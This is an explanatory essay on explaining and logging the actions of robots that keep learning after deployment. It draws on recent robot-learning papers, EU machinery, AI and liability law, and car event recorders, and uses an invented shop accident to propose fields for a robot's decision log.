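# Explaining the Actions of Robots That Keep Learning After Deployment

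## Why a learning robot is hard to explain

A robot that keeps learning after deployment changes its behaviour as it gains experience. Most factory robots instead repeat a program that engineers wrote and tested before installation, until someone replaces it. In a shop, a home or a street, the people, objects and light are never exactly the same twice, so researchers have begun to build robots for these places that keep improving after deployment.

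Explaining a robot's action means answering someone who asks why the robot did it. The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) bases its review of robot explanation on the same link between explanation and cause. For a learning robot, that history includes software that may no longer exist and a situation that nobody can recreate.

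### From camera image to motor command

The robot's policy is a learned function that turns what the robot senses, and its instruction, into movements. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on a fleet of 96 robots, represents the policy as π_θ(A_t | o_t, g), where o_t is the observation at time t (camera images and joint readings), g is the worded instruction, and θ is the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A_t is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the policy issues at once. This is a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different chunks on different occasions.

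*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two seven-joint arms, a camera at the head and one at each wrist. Suppose the robot is told to put a certain carton back in the cooler. An image encoder converts the three camera images into lists of numbers, and a language model of about 2 billion parameters combines these with the words of the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and reshapes it in several steps into a chunk of 30 target positions for the joints. The robot carries out the chunk in one second, and the system then produces the next chunk from new images. A large neural network that turns images and words into movements in this way is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

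An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to success, failure or a time limit. The longer tasks that Wang and colleagues set, such as brewing tea or packing shoes, typically take three to five minutes, so the robot makes 180 to 300 decisions, one per second. It receives one reward for all of them at the end, 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and nobody records the reason for any decision.

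A programmed factory arm is easier to explain. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, put such machines on the lowest of five levels of robot control, where they follow fixed trajectories or respond to simple triggers and do not adapt as conditions change. If the arm hits a crate, an engineer can find the line of code that sent the gripper to that position and the sensor reading that triggered the line. Unless the fault was mechanical, such as a worn gearbox, that explanation is more or less complete. Kube and colleagues call classical control deterministic but inflexible. The fixed program that makes the arm inflexible also lets the engineer read its behaviour from the code.

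A learned policy has no single line of code that explains an action. Its behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together, and an engineer learns almost nothing by inspecting one of them. If the policy is frozen after installation, she can at least rerun it on yesterday's images as often as she likes, just as she could with a programmed arm. A robot that keeps learning loses this advantage unless someone has saved the old versions of its policy.

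### Three ways behaviour changes after deployment

In fleet learning, a central computer trains one shared policy on episodes from many robots and sends the updated policy back to them. A robot may therefore develop a new habit because of something that happened to another robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes training software that responds to a failed episode by searching the fleet's successful episodes for stretches that resemble the moments before the failure. The software then uses those stretches more often in training, so a failure at one workstation changes how every arm on that task moves.

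One robot's parameters can also change while it works, without changing any other robot's. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, refine a policy as it runs, using step-by-step signals of task progress as the reward. If a robot adapts its own copy this way, the resulting parameters may exist only on that robot, and perhaps only until the task ends. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, point out that an update can alter the next actions before the update's consequences are known. They therefore keep each candidate update separate from the live policy, test it on the observations that follow, and adopt it only if those observations support it.

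A robot's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. The change then comes from its adaptation state, meaning whatever shapes behaviour besides the parameters: memory, recent context, calibration and internal estimates of the surroundings. In *VLRLA* (2026), a memory of past interactions and rewards steers a policy with fixed parameters. The system in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) conditions each action on a sample of observations and actions from the same episode. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey of such methods, write the policy as π_θ(· | h_t, C_t), where h_t is the history of the current attempt and C_t is everything else supplied as context, such as demonstrations, corrections and memories of earlier attempts. Adaptation with fixed parameters changes only h_t and C_t, while online learning changes the parameters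 θ.

An experiment in *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a robot's actions can depend on what it saw earlier. Its policy takes in a stretch of past video along with the current images. In simulated tasks, the researchers edited only the past video and kept the model, the instruction, the current observation and the robot's state the same. In one task, the robot had to find a red block that had earlier disappeared under one of several covers. When the researchers spliced in footage from another run, with the block under a different cover, the policy chose that other cover. In a counting task, they blanked out one completed pick-and-place movement, and the count fell by exactly one, so the robot picked once more than it should have. Edits to irrelevant footage changed nothing. An engineer who had saved only the exact parameters and the final image could therefore rerun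 the decision and get a different action from the one the robot took.

Huang and colleagues recommend telling these sources of change apart by removing them one at a time. This means clearing the memory, suppressing retrieved episodes, or restoring the old parameters, then checking whether the old behaviour returns. The tests require matched task conditions, which a laboratory can supply but a one-time accident among customers cannot.

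### A bottle at 14:32

In an invented example, sixteen shop robots share a policy of 3 billion parameters. A server updates the policy every five minutes over an eight-hour day, producing 96 versions, and the robots work in episodes of up to five minutes. At 14:32, robot 7 knocks a bottle off a shelf onto a customer. Twenty minutes later, the server has issued four newer versions. The setting is plausible because Wang and colleagues trained one policy across 16 robots, four of them on grocery restocking, and reached an average score of 0.95 over eight tasks.

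Explaining why a robot acted as it did requires four facts: what the robot sensed, what chose the action, how that choice was made at that moment, and how the environment changed in response.

**What the robot sensed.** The images and joint readings that entered the policy just before 14:32 are lost unless someone arranged to save them. An engineer could recreate the scene for a factory arm by putting the crate back, but in the invented shop the customer has left, the bottle is broken and other people have moved the stock. Learning makes the loss worse because the robot's decisions depend on more than the last image. On their physical robot, Yin and colleagues gave the policy up to 60 seconds of past video at two frames a second, so any of up to 120 frames might have changed a decision. A memory that spans earlier episodes goes back even further.

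The time of an action is not enough to identify what chose it. In fleet systems such as *SOP* (2026), a robot takes on new parameters between episodes, so at 14:32 robot 7 would still be running the version it had when its current episode began, possibly some minutes earlier. Its neighbours might be running other versions, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* allows among robots on the same task. A human may also have been in control. In the fleet of Wang and colleagues, operators can take over when an attempt needs correction, and the training data include their movements alongside the policy's.

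Even with the inputs and the right version of the policy, it is hard to establish how the robot decided at that moment. The computation runs through billions of parameters and starts from random noise, so a rerun may not produce the same actions. "Why" questions also tend to be contrastive, as Marfil and colleagues note. The customer wants to know why the arm swung left, towards her, rather than right. Answering her requires working out what the arm would have done if one thing, such as the bottle's position, had been different. That test needs the same policy and an altered version of the same scene, but learning has replaced the policy and the shop no longer has the scene. Testing the current policy would only show what that policy would do.

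Explaining a robot's accident requires knowing how the world responded to its commands, as well as what the commands were. When an arm has an accident while handling a bottle, it may have followed its targets exactly while a customer leaned in, or its gripper may have slipped on a wet label. If the robot carries out actions in one-second chunks, as in the system of Wang and colleagues, the arm can also continue for most of a second based on images taken before the bottle began to wobble. The robot's actions change its surroundings and therefore what it senses next, so an early slip alters every later input. Kube and colleagues stress that this feedback sets robotics apart from work on fixed collections of text or pictures.

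The accident is then used in training. Under the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, an operator would mark the episode as a failure, just as they would for a misplaced carton, and the software would use the episode's last few seconds to decide which successful movements to practise more. The method keeps failed episodes only as temporary search queries and never imitates their actions. This makes good sense for performance, but it means that the fleet starts to move away from the behaviour under inquiry before anybody has examined it.

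### Who asks, and what would satisfy them

People often use transparency, explanation and interpretability interchangeably when discussing robots, but the terms mean different things. Transparency is whether the people who build and run the robot disclose that it learns, what data it learns from, and what it records. An explanation is about one event and is meant for a particular person. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow the computation inside it.

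Transparency, interpretability and explanation do not always occur together. The invented shop could put up a notice about its learning robots and publish its data policy, and still not know why the bottle fell. An engineer might trace the fall to a badly aligned wrist camera without interpreting any of the robot's parameters. A perfectly interpretable control policy would not help much if nobody had kept the inputs from 14:32.

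An explanation can also satisfy the listener and be false. People expect reasons, and "the robot judged that it had enough room" sounds like one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning framework does not explicitly model execution safety, and its reward depends only on whether the task succeeded. The robot may have learned careful habits from the human demonstrations, but the reward includes no tradeoff between a customer's safety and a stocked shelf, so a claim that the policy weighed the two and chose badly would be made up.

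What counts as a good answer depends on who is asking. Marfil and colleagues report the view of two other reviewers, Sakai and Nagai, that "why" is the hardest question for a robot to answer and that the answer must fit the asker's intentions. The customer in the invented shop, a bystander who never agreed to work with a robot, needs a short, true account in ordinary words and wants to know whether the same thing could happen again. The operator, here the shop, must decide within minutes whether to stop robot 7 or all sixteen, so a rough answer now is more useful to it than an exact one next month. The decision depends on whether the fault lies in the shared policy or in something peculiar to robot 7.

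An engineer needs an exact explanation, including the inputs, the model version and the adaptation state, so that she can reproduce the movement and check that a repair removes it. An investigator needs much the same material plus a timeline, and must be able to trust it without relying on the manufacturer's word. The ethical black box, a proposed flight recorder for robots, is meant for this kind of inquiry. A court is less interested in the mechanism itself than in who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it, and whether the evidence is good enough to answer those questions.

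### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper called *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and know enough to predict its behaviour. Either the manufacturer or the operator meets that condition for an ordinary machine, but neither does for one that keeps learning in use, because its behaviour depends on experience it gathers after leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harms these machines will cause, so society must either give them up or live with the gap. In the invented case, the programmers never specified the swing of the arm, the shop could not have predicted it, and the version that produced it may have been a few minutes old.

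Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in 2015 that whether such a gap opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that the machine's complexity does not make it inevitable. People chose to let the sixteen robots learn among customers, set the refresh at five minutes, and decided whether to keep the old versions. Those decisions were entirely predictable to the people who made them. The reply seems right about liability, which the law can attach to the decision to deploy. It is less convincing about blame for the particular movement, since a company can take every reasonable precaution and still be surprised by its own policy. But a company can honestly plead surprise only if it can find out what happened, which depends on what it chose to record.

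## What laws and standards require to be recorded and explained

European law limits that choice. From January 2027, makers of new robots must build them to keep certain logs, and courts will soon have wider powers to order a company to disclose its files to an injured customer. Most of the logging duties apply to the parts of a machine that protect people, which usually don't include the policy that moved the bottle. On a narrow reading of the rules, a maker could comply fully and still have no record of which version of the policy robot 7 was running at 14:32.

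### Logs under the Machinery Regulation

The main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves, and so includes shop robots. It excludes motor vehicles, machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's separate rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The maker of a home robot might therefore argue that none of these logs are required.

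*Machine head* (Murphy, 2026), an article by an in-house lawyer at an automation company, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the substantive rules start. Machines that reach the EU market before then stay under the 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). We assume that the sixteen invented robots reach it on or after that date.

Annex III of the Regulation lists the health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires a machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software and of any modification of the installed software or its configuration. "Intervention" here means interference with the software, not a human taking over the arm. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to show that information at any time. This display would not help with robot 7, because at 14:52 it would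 show only what was installed at that moment. The evidence of modifications might help, but section 1.1.9 does not specify how long it must be kept or who may read it.

Section 1.2.1 sets retention periods for two kinds of records. Point (f) of its general list requires a "tracing log" of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale, available for five years after the upload. A further clause applies only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", which roughly means machines that learn. Their makers must enable recording of how software-based safety systems reach safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity with Annex III to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. Neither clause gives the customer, her lawyer or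 the shop a right to see the records.

What these records must contain depends on what counts as a safety function. The Regulation defines it as a function that fulfils a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. On a shop robot, this might be slowing the arm when someone comes near. Suppose engineers wrote a program to do this on robot 7 and kept it separate from the policy. The five-year log would then list the versions of that program, perhaps only one in a year. The one-year record should show whether the program detected the customer at 14:32 and how it responded. This would be very useful to an investigator, but it would not identify the policy version that swung the arm left.

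If the maker instead relies on the policy to keep the arm away from people, the policy performs a safety function, so its versions belong in the five-year log and its safety decisions in the one-year record. The maker also can't self-certify the machine because, as Murphy explains, an outside body must inspect machines whose safety systems use machine learning. This inspection requirement gives makers a good reason to keep learning out of the safety system, which also keeps the learned policy out of the logs.

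A wider reading is possible, because point (f) covers data about interventions as well as versions of safety software, and section 1.1.9 expressly includes legitimate changes. If a server makes an intervention each time it sends robot 7 new parameters, the log would need up to 96 entries a day. Murphy reads the two clauses together and describes a five-year log of interventions and updates, without limiting the updates to safety software. A maker could argue that parameters are only data that the software reads. That argument looks weak against section 1.1.9, which also covers changes of configuration, but it is stronger against the five-year period, which runs from an upload of safety software. So the robot probably has to collect some evidence of each refresh, but it is unclear how long that evidence must be kept. Even a complete log would only identify the versions, since neither clause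 requires anyone to save the parameters themselves.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes a request from four European industry associations, including those for makers of machine tools and construction equipment, to delay the rules on corruption and tracing logs until 11 December 2027. The associations estimate that compliance would cost more than a million euros per platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed an earlier version of the request, arguing that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so if given more time.

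In July 2026 the EU amended the Machinery Regulation through an omnibus law on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but did not include the delay. That autumn, RISE's *Webinar*, a notice from a Swedish research institute, still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date. A draft standard, prEN 50742, may clarify the disputed wording. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), a catalogue entry for the draft, lists the design of logging and evidence collection among the draft's uses. The Commission's official guide may also help, although IBF Solutions warns that its chapters on corruption and control systems are still drafts.

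### Event logs under the AI Act

The omnibus law also changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machines. The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three purposes of these logs: to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to help the provider monitor it after sale, and to help the deployer monitor its operation. In the invented case, the provider is the robot's maker and the deployer is the shop.

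Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly those on personal data, provide otherwise. That exception matters for a robot whose cameras film customers all day. According to the appliedAI Institute, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

Article 12 does not require robot logs to include the model version, but many would anyway. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists model versions among the things current approaches typically record, along with inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors. The paper argues that such logs are still insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was doing what and who was supposed to be watching. The same objection applies to a shop robot. If its log gave the exact version at 14:32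 but not whether a human was steering the arm by then, an investigator could pursue the wrong cause. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that became a draft international standard in 2025, might eventually settle which fields to record.

These duties no longer apply directly to machinery, however. The omnibus law moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, and only a handful of the Act's articles, not including Articles 12 and 19, apply to AI systems under the laws in that part. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and those must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, expects that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Other high-risk systems remain subject to the Act's own rules, which start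 to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The omnibus law requires the Commission to carry over the technical requirements, including Article 12, and the provider's duties on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to keep logs. If the Commission follows the list closely, the invented shop will have no duty to keep logs by this route, even if the useful data are stored on its premises.

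It is also doubtful that the new requirements would cover robot 7's policy. They will apply to high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. The omnibus law excludes AI used solely for purposes such as automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a policy that can knock a bottle onto someone does not seem to be excluded. But AI counts as high-risk only if the law also requires an outside assessment of the product, and the Machinery Regulation's categories for machine learning require one only where the learning system ensures a safety function. Because a separate program protects the customer, the bottle-handling policy is probably exempt again.

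Where the duties do apply, the incident rules could matter as much as the logs. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious harm to a person's health qualifies, but a bruise would not. The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule was not written for systems that update every five minutes. Taken literally, it restricts changes that investigators make, while the server's routine updates could continue.

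### Disclosure after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is more useful to an injured customer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The customer could ask for evidence about what controlled the arm without knowing that a version log exists.

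A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows either an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. If the manufacturer of robot 7 had neglected its tracing log, the customer could cite the breach, but the manufacturer would answer that the logging rule is meant to preserve evidence, not to prevent bottles from falling. A manufacturer could similarly argue that the word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation reserves its compliance logs for authorities. Courts have not decided this question because the clause does not yet apply.

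The Directive does not require anyone to record anything, but a manufacturer that keeps no logs takes a risk. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. A manufacturer with no record from 14:32 might then have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

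The Directive also requires a court judging whether a product is defective to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, the law therefore largely closes the gap that Matthias described, without requiring anyone to explain why the arm swung.

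### What car makers must record

Rules for automated cars come closer to requiring the records an investigator of robot 7 would want. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder that stores a timestamped entry when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. For each entry, the software present at that moment must be identifiable. The recorder overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, and national law decides who may read them. It stores no camera images, so it can show which software was present but not what that software responded to. China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires data about the vehicle's surroundings.

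The United States relies on reports filed after crashes. Since 2021 its road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Under the 2025 version of the order, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. The form has separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may withhold the version fields, the narrative and the answer on whether the car was within its intended operating conditions by claiming that they are confidential business information. The agency still receives the withheld entries, but outside researchers do not, so they cannot compare that company's crashes before and after an update.

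A car maker issues a software release perhaps every few weeks, to thousands of cars at once, so the version field is easy to fill in. The invented shop fleet changes version far more often, but the obstacles to a version field for robots are all practical. The table shows how far the existing rules are from requiring one.

| Rule | What it requires | How long | Who may see it | Would it identify robot 7's version? |
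|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9 | Robot collects evidence of software changes | No period given | No reader specified | Probably, if a refresh counts as a change |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1(f) | Robot logs interventions and safety-software versions | Five years after upload | National authority | Only on a wide reading, or if the policy has a safety function |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1, learning machines | Robot records safety-related decisions | One year after collection | National authority | No, but it may show whether the protection worked |
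| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (for machinery, through new rules by August 2028) | High-risk AI logs events; provider keeps the logs | At least six months | Authorities, on request | Doubtful: the policy may not be high-risk, and no version field exists |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer discloses evidence it holds | No duty to keep records | Claimant, through the court | Only if the manufacturer kept a record |
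| UN Regulation No. 157 | Car records events and identifies its software | Until overwriting, subject to national law | National law decides | Not applicable; it would for a car |
| US crash-reporting order | Company reports the crash and software version | One report per crash, with updates | NHTSA; the public, unless the company claims confidentiality | Not applicable; it would for a car |

### Duties to explain

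European law has much less on explanation than on record-keeping. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but only for systems on its list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A robot's arm movement is not such a decision, so the right does not cover it.

The Machinery Regulation has one relevant clause, in its section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, "such as what it is going to do and why". This protects the people who run or service the machine, but it doesn't give a customer an account of something that has already happened. The clause is also hard to apply to a policy that issues one second of movement at a time, because the policy has no plan beyond that second. The maker would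 have to communicate the robot's instruction instead. For example, a screen on robot 7 could show that it was restocking the top shelf because a member of staff had asked it to. That would be true and useful to someone standing nearby, but it would give no information about the swing to the left.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard, is more specific. It defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that is relevant to the causes of a behaviour and presented in a form that suits the recipient. It has separate sets of levels, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal advisers. The standard does not set a minimum level for every product, so a buyer or regulator has to choose one.

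For users, here the shop's staff, level 1 is a manual from the maker with general principles and example situations. Level 2 makes this material interactive, so that staff can rehearse with a virtual robot. At level 3, staff can ask the robot about its most recent activity and get a brief, immediate explanation. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the robot explains its behaviour continuously and adjusts the explanation to the user's needs.

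Learning causes problems even at level 1, because a manual written in January may describe habits that the fleet has dropped by March. Level 3 requires a cause, which the policy does not supply, so the maker would have to add a separate program to explain the robot's actions. To meet the standard's definition, that program would need access to what the policy actually responded to. At level 4, the policy version also matters. If the shop manager asks at 14:52 what robot 7 would do with a bottle near the edge and a customer on its left, the answer would describe the robot's policy at that time, which may not be the one that knocked the bottle down.

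## What to log on the robot

The most concrete proposal for a robot's accident log is *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), which predates most of these rules. In it, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators need such a device to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one. Writing for bidt, a Bavarian research institute, Jirotka called it startling that social robots were already dealing with people in unplanned settings without an established process for investigating their accidents.

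### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. One record in the box describes the robot, including its maker and the person responsible for it. Another gives the number of stored entries and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest hold operating data: each motor's commanded and actual positions, readings from touch, infrared and motion sensors, camera frames, sound clips, typed or spoken commands, and the robot's decisions. Apart from a header, the only required fields in an operating record are the robot's clock time and a checksum.

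The decision field holds a numerical code and, if available, a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot logs code 20, "obstacle detected", as it turns left to avoid something on its right. This works for a robot whose programmers listed its possible decisions and a reason for each, but the policy on robot 7 has no such list. The robot's maker could fill the field with a sentence from a language model, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on software agents, distinguishes rerunning a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

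The draft's default recording intervals are also too long for robot 7. The box stores motor positions every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. A robot that issues one-second action chunks makes ten decisions for every frame stored, so the box would lack the images behind nine of them. A maker could record more often and still follow the draft, since these intervals are only defaults.

The draft Ethical Black Box standard has no field for the version of a learned policy. It has an optional version number for the robot, but this appears only in the single record that describes the robot, so it can't record changes to a policy that updates every five minutes. A maker could put the policy version in one of the draft's free fields, but another maker might use that field for something else. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield described the draft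 as incomplete and asked for comments. His team had by then built boxes for two small research robots. *AUDITA* (2026) presents its own record, which covers several AI agents acting together, as a successor to the ethical black box.

### What a learning robot must add

A learning robot's log should record the model version behind each decision, because it may be unclear which version the robot was running at a given time. Collective Experience Learning, the 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, has a good mechanism for this. Each request for actions identifies the robot's workstation, control process, episode and step. The reply repeats these identifiers and adds the version of the policy that computed the actions.

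A version label can still be wrong. The system for auditing AI agents in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model the researcher requested and the model the provider reports, since one name may not always refer to the same underlying model. Robot 7 could also log a hash of the parameters it loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The robot would need to calculate it only once per version. The hash identifies the parameters but cannot restore them, so someone must also keep the checkpoint.

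The log should also include the policy's exact inputs. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) explains that a chat log is not an exact record of what a language model received, because converting the text back into the model's numerical units can produce different units. Its software therefore records inputs and outputs as they enter and leave the model. Camera images pose a similar problem for robots. The draft standard stores them as JPEG files, which discard fine detail, and a policy may respond differently to the compressed images. Robot 7 should store its images exactly as they enter the network, after cropping and shrinking.

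Each record should include the adaptation state along with those inputs. If a policy takes in a minute of past video, copying up to 120 earlier frames into every record would multiply the size of the log. The robot can instead store each frame once and list the identifiers of the frames used for each decision. *Retriever* (2026), a framework for robot manipulation, lists such identifiers among the requirements for exact replay, along with event times, timing decisions, and random seeds or the random outputs themselves. The record should also include any memories the system retrieved and the calibration in use.

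Logging the noise itself is safer than logging only the random seed, the number from which software generates its random values. A seed takes almost no space, but it reproduces the same noise only if the software draws its random numbers in the same order. That is hard to guarantee when a server computes actions for several robots at once, as in Collective Experience Learning. Each chunk in that system has 30 steps of 16 numbers, so its noise is 480 numbers, or about 2 KB.

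The arm may not do exactly what the policy commanded. In one comparison method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robot carries out all 30 steps of an action chunk in one mode but only 10 in another. A safety program may also slow or stop the arm partway through. The log therefore needs the full chunk, the part executed, any change the safety program made, and the measured movement. If the recorder reads the motor commands only after the safety program has changed them, an investigator might wrongly attribute a stop to the policy. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, keeps both committed and measured targets in its event log.

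Human interventions need to be logged just as precisely. When operators corrected the robots during the early training of Collective Experience Learning, the software marked each frame as the policy's action or the operator's. Training then skipped the start of each takeover, where operators may hesitate or move abruptly, but an investigator would want to see those moments. The software also stopped querying the policy while a human was in control, so a log made this way cannot show whether the policy would have avoided an accident if the operator had not taken over.

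All these entries depend on accurate clocks. The robot, its safety program and the server may each use a different clock. If two clocks differ by 300 milliseconds, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the arm stopped before the safety program detected the customer. The draft standard includes both the robot's time and the box's time. Robot 7 should also synchronise its clocks regularly and log the remaining difference.

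Even a careful log can miss what happens inside a component. The software in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) automatically records what enters and leaves each component, but records the steps inside only if the component's programmer asked for them. If robot 7's memory module filtered out a relevant episode before passing its results on, the log would show only the results.

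### A decision record for robot 7

The table shows an invented record for the decision during which the bottle fell. In this example, the server issued version 1 at 09:00 and a new version every five minutes after that.

| Field | Invented entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Robot 7, episode 58, decision 196; episode began at 14:28:51 | Places the decision in the attempt |
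| Time | Images captured 14:32:06.120; chunk issued 14:32:06.310; robot clock 4 ms ahead of server | Puts events in order |
| Instruction | "Restock the top shelf" | Shows what staff asked for |
| Sensor inputs | Three images as the network received them; 16 joint and gripper readings | Allows a rerun |
| Model version | Server assigned 66; robot loaded 66, parameter hash 9c41… | Identifies the policy and checks the label |
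| Adaptation state | Identifiers of 120 past frames; calibration from 08:40; no retrieved episodes | Restores the rest of the context |
| Starting noise | 480 numbers | Removes one source of variation from a rerun |
| Chunk issued | 30 target positions for each arm | Shows what the policy commanded |
| Part executed | Targets 1 to 22 | Separates commands from actions |
| Safety program | Stopped the arm after target 22; person within 0.4 m | Shows whether and when protection worked |
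| Measured movement | Joint positions, 30 times a second | Reveals a slip or mechanical fault |
| Control | Policy; no human takeover in this episode | Rules out an operator's movement |
| Missing data | No images; one joint reading | Shows where the record is incomplete |
| Record format | Format 3 | Explains what an empty field means |
| Previous record | Hash e07b… | Helps to detect later changes |

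Version 67 existed by 14:30, but robot 7 was still finishing an episode it had begun with version 66, so the server's newest version at 14:32 would be the wrong one to test.

The interventions field records that there were none instead of being left blank. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an empty field can mean that nothing happened, that the recorder missed an event, or that an older format represented the event differently. For the same reason, every record needs to include its format version.

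The training server should also keep a record of how it made version 66. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot training data, requires each policy to retain the evidence and data rules that produced it. The robot does not need its own copy, since the model version links its logs to the server's record.

### Why a training log is not an accident log

A learning fleet already sends much of this material to its training server, but it still needs a second log because some episodes can be lost before they reach the server. In Collective Experience Learning, each robot gathers an episode locally and sends it only after an operator has labelled it a success or a failure. If the robot's control process fails first, the system starts a new process and discards the unfinished episode.

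In a 96-robot run with just under seven hours of operation, 30 faults affected 22 robots. Most began with computers or networks, but nine began with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors. The paper gives a triggered joint limit as an example of a passing fault. An arm might trigger that limit by hitting a shelf, and the system could then discard the only recording of the impact. The system also terminates a process that stops responding, without waiting to see whether it is just slow. Training loses at most one episode this way, but an investigator might need that episode.

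A finished episode may not survive for long either. Training keeps successful episodes in a rolling store, which holds roughly 50 minutes of successful work per robot, given its size and the number of robots sharing it. The server also archives new episodes in batches of eight to reload them after a crash. A failed attempt serves only as a temporary search query. The query covers at most three seconds and leaves out the last third of a second, because those frames may show only a delay in marking the failure. In an accident, the omitted frames might show the bottle hitting the customer.

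An accident log needs almost the opposite rules from a training log. It should save data to disk as they arrive, keep unfinished episodes, and delete ordinary successes before failures. The two logs can share cameras and identifiers, but whoever designs the training system should not decide alone what the accident log deletes.

### How much data this produces

In the 96-robot run, a typical episode of packing a phone into its box took up 1.58 GB, and each robot finished an episode about every four minutes. That is about 23.7 GB an hour per robot and 2.3 TB an hour for the fleet. At the same rate, the sixteen invented shop robots would produce about 3 TB in an eight-hour day.

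Images account for almost all of the 1.58 GB. The policy receives three colour images at a time, each 224 pixels square, which together take up 0.45 MB, and the episode contained about 3,500 such sets. The cameras' original images are larger, and storing them uncompressed would multiply the volume by about twenty.

But most of the recorded images are never used in a decision. The system records about 30 sets of images a second, while robot 7 makes only one decision a second. Logging only the current images used for each decision would take about 1.6 GB an hour for robot 7, or 208 GB a day for all sixteen robots. Logs for a policy that also uses two past frames a second would take perhaps twice that. The images between decisions still matter because they may show a customer leaning towards the shelf, but ordinary compressed video is good enough for a person to watch. Storing exact images for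 rerunning decisions and compressed video for people would take far less space than the training log.

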